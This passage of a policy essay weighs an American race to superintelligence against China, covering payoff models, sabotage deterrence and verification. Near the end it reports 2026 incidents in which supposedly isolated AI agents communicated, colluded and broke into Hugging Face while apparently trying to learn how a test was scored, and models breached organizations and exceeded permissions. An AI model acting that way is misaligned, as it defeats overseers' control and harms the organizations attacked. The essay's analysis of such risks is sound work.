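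Spying makes the problem worse. If China can steal the research, the United States funds both countries' progress, but preventing the theft gives China more reason to attack.

The same assumptions make losing control of the AI more dangerous, because an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman argue that these assumptions also make loss of control more likely. One country could pull decisively ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast, since gradual improvement would give others time to catch up or intervene. But rapid improvement would leave engineers little time to find out whether methods that controlled one system still worked on the next.

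Finally, whoever controlled the AI would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too. A small group of officials or executives could ignore Congress and the courts, or stage a coup. A project built quickly and in secret would do little to prevent such a takeover, even though the usual reason for wanting America to win the race is to protect democracy from a Chinese dictatorship.

This is a good argument against people who hold both assumptions, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did when he called for a state project. It is much weaker against an official who thinks AI will strengthen the economy and the military gradually. But that official has no need for a sprint to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman do not object to trying to stay ahead in technology generally.

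The weakest part of the argument is the claim that race framing could lead to a deliberate attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet atomic bomb program during the four years when it alone had the bomb. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Rendall and colleagues point out that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine either rival attacking a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think the danger would grow if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Leaders might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as President Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba.

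A race could also lead to war without anyone planning it. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they would win. Each side would have more reason to fight over Taiwan, which China claims, if it thought the island's chips would decide the future. This seems a more likely route to war than a surprise attack on data centers.

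### When restraint makes sense

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state could accept all of these dangers and still race. In their example, the United States thinks its own superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, an outcome it considers as bad as losing control of its own. A government that cares only about its own survival would therefore build one.

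The choice is closer if the government counts the other dangers. Suppose building also carries a separate 5 percent chance of a ruinous war and a 5 percent chance of a coup. The chance of avoiding all three disasters is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 percent, so the total risk from building is about 19 percent, against 20 percent for holding back. Small errors in any of these guesses would change which option looks safer.

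The example also treats China's behavior as fixed. Katzke and Futerman think it depends on what the United States does, and they describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will. They assign each state a value of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let q be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is worth 10q, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Restraint is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, restraint could be the better choice for the United States even if it thought China would probably race.

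That result depends almost entirely on how little a state gains by racing alone. If it gains 9 instead of 2, each side must be more than 50 percent confident that the other won't race. If it gains 12, the situation becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust is enough because racing is better for each side whatever the other does. The disagreement is therefore about whether a lone racer would get control of the world or an AI that nobody controls.

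Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use payoffs more favorable to racing: 3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for being left behind. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the narrow sense that the United States does equally well either way if it is certain that China will hold back. If it has any doubt, racing is better.

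Their case therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes China more likely to race. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that China holds back if the United States races. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. Restraint is worth three times the chance that China holds back in response, so it is better only if that chance is above 47 percent, more than double the chance if the United States races.

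An American crash program could provoke a race with China if China is not trying to build superintelligence now, as much of the evidence suggests. Chinese leaders would infer that Washington expected the technology to decide the contest between the two countries, and they would find that hard to ignore. If China had already secretly started racing, American restraint would do much less to prevent a race.

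### Intelligence on the rival

A state project would need to know what China is doing, since so much depends on it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes an office to track Chinese progress. It could monitor the electricity use of Chinese data centers, follow chip smuggling, and keep lists of the most important companies and researchers. She wants it kept separate from the people building the AI, because builders who want more money or fewer rules have a reason to exaggerate how close China is.

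DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic in January 2025, and commentators called it a new "Sputnik moment". Later analysis suggested that anyone extending existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. An office that had published such a forecast in advance might have reduced the panic.

Telling teams where they stand in a race can raise the overall risk of disaster, according to a finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that Bova and colleagues cite. In the racing model, a leader that learns it is far ahead can take more care, but one that learns it is barely ahead will take less. Accurate intelligence helps most when the government has been overestimating its rival, the mistake that race framing encourages.

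Learning that a rival is behind may do little to stop a crash program. The Alsos mission found in 1944 that Germany had no bomb, and the Manhattan Project continued anyway. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to keep the option of abandoning the sprint, but the pauses she proposes depend on signs that the AI itself has become dangerous. It would be worth adding a date on which the government must decide again whether to continue, using the latest evidence about China. Otherwise, the intelligence office's findings could have no effect on the project even if they were correct.

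### Using a lead for safety

Aschenbrenner answers these worries by arguing that the United States should get far enough ahead to slow down later. The racing model partly supports him. At an enmity of 0.4, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the level of safety it allows from 0.5 to complete safety.

Such a lead is hard to get without provoking the rival. If China responds to an American sprint with one of its own, the lead may not grow at all, and the two countries will probably become more hostile. Spies can also erase much of the lead by stealing model weights, which companies protect poorly.

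Racing also reduces the time researchers have to study AI systems, even though it is supposed to give them more. If development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and that those systems may help with the research. They have a point, since a method that works on a weak AI may fail on a strong one. But this is a reason to build a strong AI and then stop to examine it, and a race makes stopping harder.

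Aschenbrenner also assumed that American leaders would choose to spend their lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this because the Trump administration has shown much more interest in dominance than in whether a superintelligence would do what people want. They add that Aschenbrenner never explained how the United States would get China to accept American safety rules afterward, short of intimidating or overthrowing the Chinese government.

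### One project instead of several

A single national project would at least end the race among American companies. Extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill, according to a summary by Shulman and his co-authors published by MIRI, a research institute where he had worked.

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose n teams have capabilities spread evenly at random between 0 and some maximum, m, and that m is smaller than e. The average gap between the best two teams is m/(n + 1), so the winner's average safety is

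m / (e(n + 1))

When m is 0.3 and e is 0.4, average safety is 12.5 percent with five teams and 25 percent with two, because the leader is usually further ahead when there are fewer teams. If four American companies facing a single Chinese competitor merged into one project, the chance of a safe result would therefore double.

But the merger would also change who is competing. The heads of two American companies may dislike each other, but they can expect to keep living in the same country whoever wins. If turning the contest into one between governments raises enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, average safety falls back to 12.5 percent, and the safety gain from the merger is lost. The case for a single project is much stronger if the government presents it as a way to slow down safely than as a way to beat China.

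A single project would also make the problem of power more serious, since no competing company would have an AI of similar strength. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts. The project would need the board's approval before training a larger model or using a new one in its own research. The board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others. This would be a real check, which the Manhattan Project lacked. But the president would probably appoint the members, and if they had been told that China was about to win, they might accept nearly any risk.

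### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes another way to prevent a race, called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. Under their proposal, each country would know that its rivals would sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, so none would try. Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort.

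The plan relies on a threat that Katzke and Futerman consider one of the main dangers of a race. That threat could keep the peace or start a war, depending on how clearly each side understands what the other will not tolerate.

Sabotage can delay a crash program. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos destroyed equipment at the plant that made heavy water for Germany's uranium research, but the plant was running again within months. The two sides were already at war, so the attackers did not risk starting one.

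Suppose the United States thinks a Chinese AI project might give China control over America, and that attacking the project might lead to nuclear war, which it considers equally bad. If an attack would stop the project, it makes sense only when Chinese control is more likely than the attack leading to war. If the risk of war is 10 percent, the United States should leave the project alone when the risk of Chinese control is 5 percent, but attack when it is 30 percent. The threat of attack is therefore weakest early on, when sabotage could be quiet and limited, and becomes believable only near the end, when leaders would have little time to check their facts.

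Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI may make projects harder to sabotage by finding and fixing weaknesses in their software. That would leave missiles as the only effective threat. A government might also attack the wrong building if its rival had hidden the real work. As chips and methods improve, developers may no longer need huge data centers that an enemy can find. The two philosophers still think deterrence deserves study, because even a temporary delay would give people time to work on safety. That seems fair, but a delay that depends on the threat of bombing is worth much less than one both governments have agreed to.

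### Checking an agreement

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be perfect to answer the usual objection to an agreement, which is that China would cheat. In their trust dilemma, each side needs only moderate confidence in the other, and satellites can detect very large data centers.

Katzke and Futerman also use research on why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promise without exposing its other military secrets. This is easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, though ordinary AI would not.

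That was doubtful when they wrote it in 2024 and is less convincing now. Companies are building huge data centers for ordinary business and train their most advanced models on the same kinds of chips that serve their customers. Satellite images show the building but not what the chips are calculating. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this with nuclear inspections, in which officials can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, a kind of physical trace that a forbidden AI calculation doesn't leave.

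She therefore recommends a program to develop ways of checking, including chips that refuse to run forbidden jobs. One research group estimated that about 18 months of concentrated work could produce a convincing prototype, while a RAND study suggested that developing and installing such technology might take several years. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so even a well-designed agreement might work for only a limited time.

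An agreement can be useful without catching every cheater. If each side expects to detect a large secret project most of the time, cheating becomes less attractive, and both have less reason to assume the worst. But today's tools probably can't support a lasting ban on superintelligence, and neither government should sign one believing they can.

### Danger without an enemy

Covid-19 gave the United States a reason to hurry that didn't depend on a foreign rival. Fear of AI itself might similarly lead governments to make safety a priority. The events of 2026 are a first test of whether it will.

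In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

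The companies did slow down. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it paused more training after further incidents and shelved the release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its permissions (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the racing model, in which a developer with close rivals never slows down voluntarily. But they were short, and the companies also had reason to fear lawsuits and angry customers.

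On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among those companies on pace, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

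President Trump refused. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had taken the position in its title by 14 September. Rendall and colleagues quote him insisting that "[w]e are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." In the racing model, a leader who is sure of its lead uses some of it for safety. Trump was sure of the lead but treated it as something to keep, which is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan because it needs a president willing to give up some of that lead.

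In terms of Kingdon's policy window, the break-ins supplied a problem and Amodei had a plan ready, but the president had no political motive to adopt it. Eisenhower was in a similar position after Sputnik. Many people were alarmed, but he did not share their view of what was at stake. The danger from AI was also less visible than Covid had been, because the incidents were break-ins at a few organizations, and the people most frightened by them were worried about what stronger systems might do later.

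The rivalry did not prevent all cooperation. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). CBS News quoted Trump as saying that same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

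A channel and talks do not limit what either country builds, but they could reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, for example if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese bank and Beijing took it for an act of war. They also let each government hear the other's worries directly, which matters a good deal if neither is yet committed to a race.

Fear of AI has therefore produced pauses and talks, but not a crash program. It gives a government a reason to build AI more slowly, which is nearly the opposite of the reason the German threat gave Roosevelt to build the bomb quickly. But it could justify hurrying the technology for checking compliance with an agreement. That task has a definite technical goal, and governments would be the customers, so it resembles the Manhattan Project and Apollo more than energy research did.

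China would not have to be the enemy in such a program. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. In 1988 the two countries also jointly tested equipment for measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests giving the AI version of this work to an Energy Department laboratory and keeping it outside the secret part of any state project, so that foreign scientists could help.
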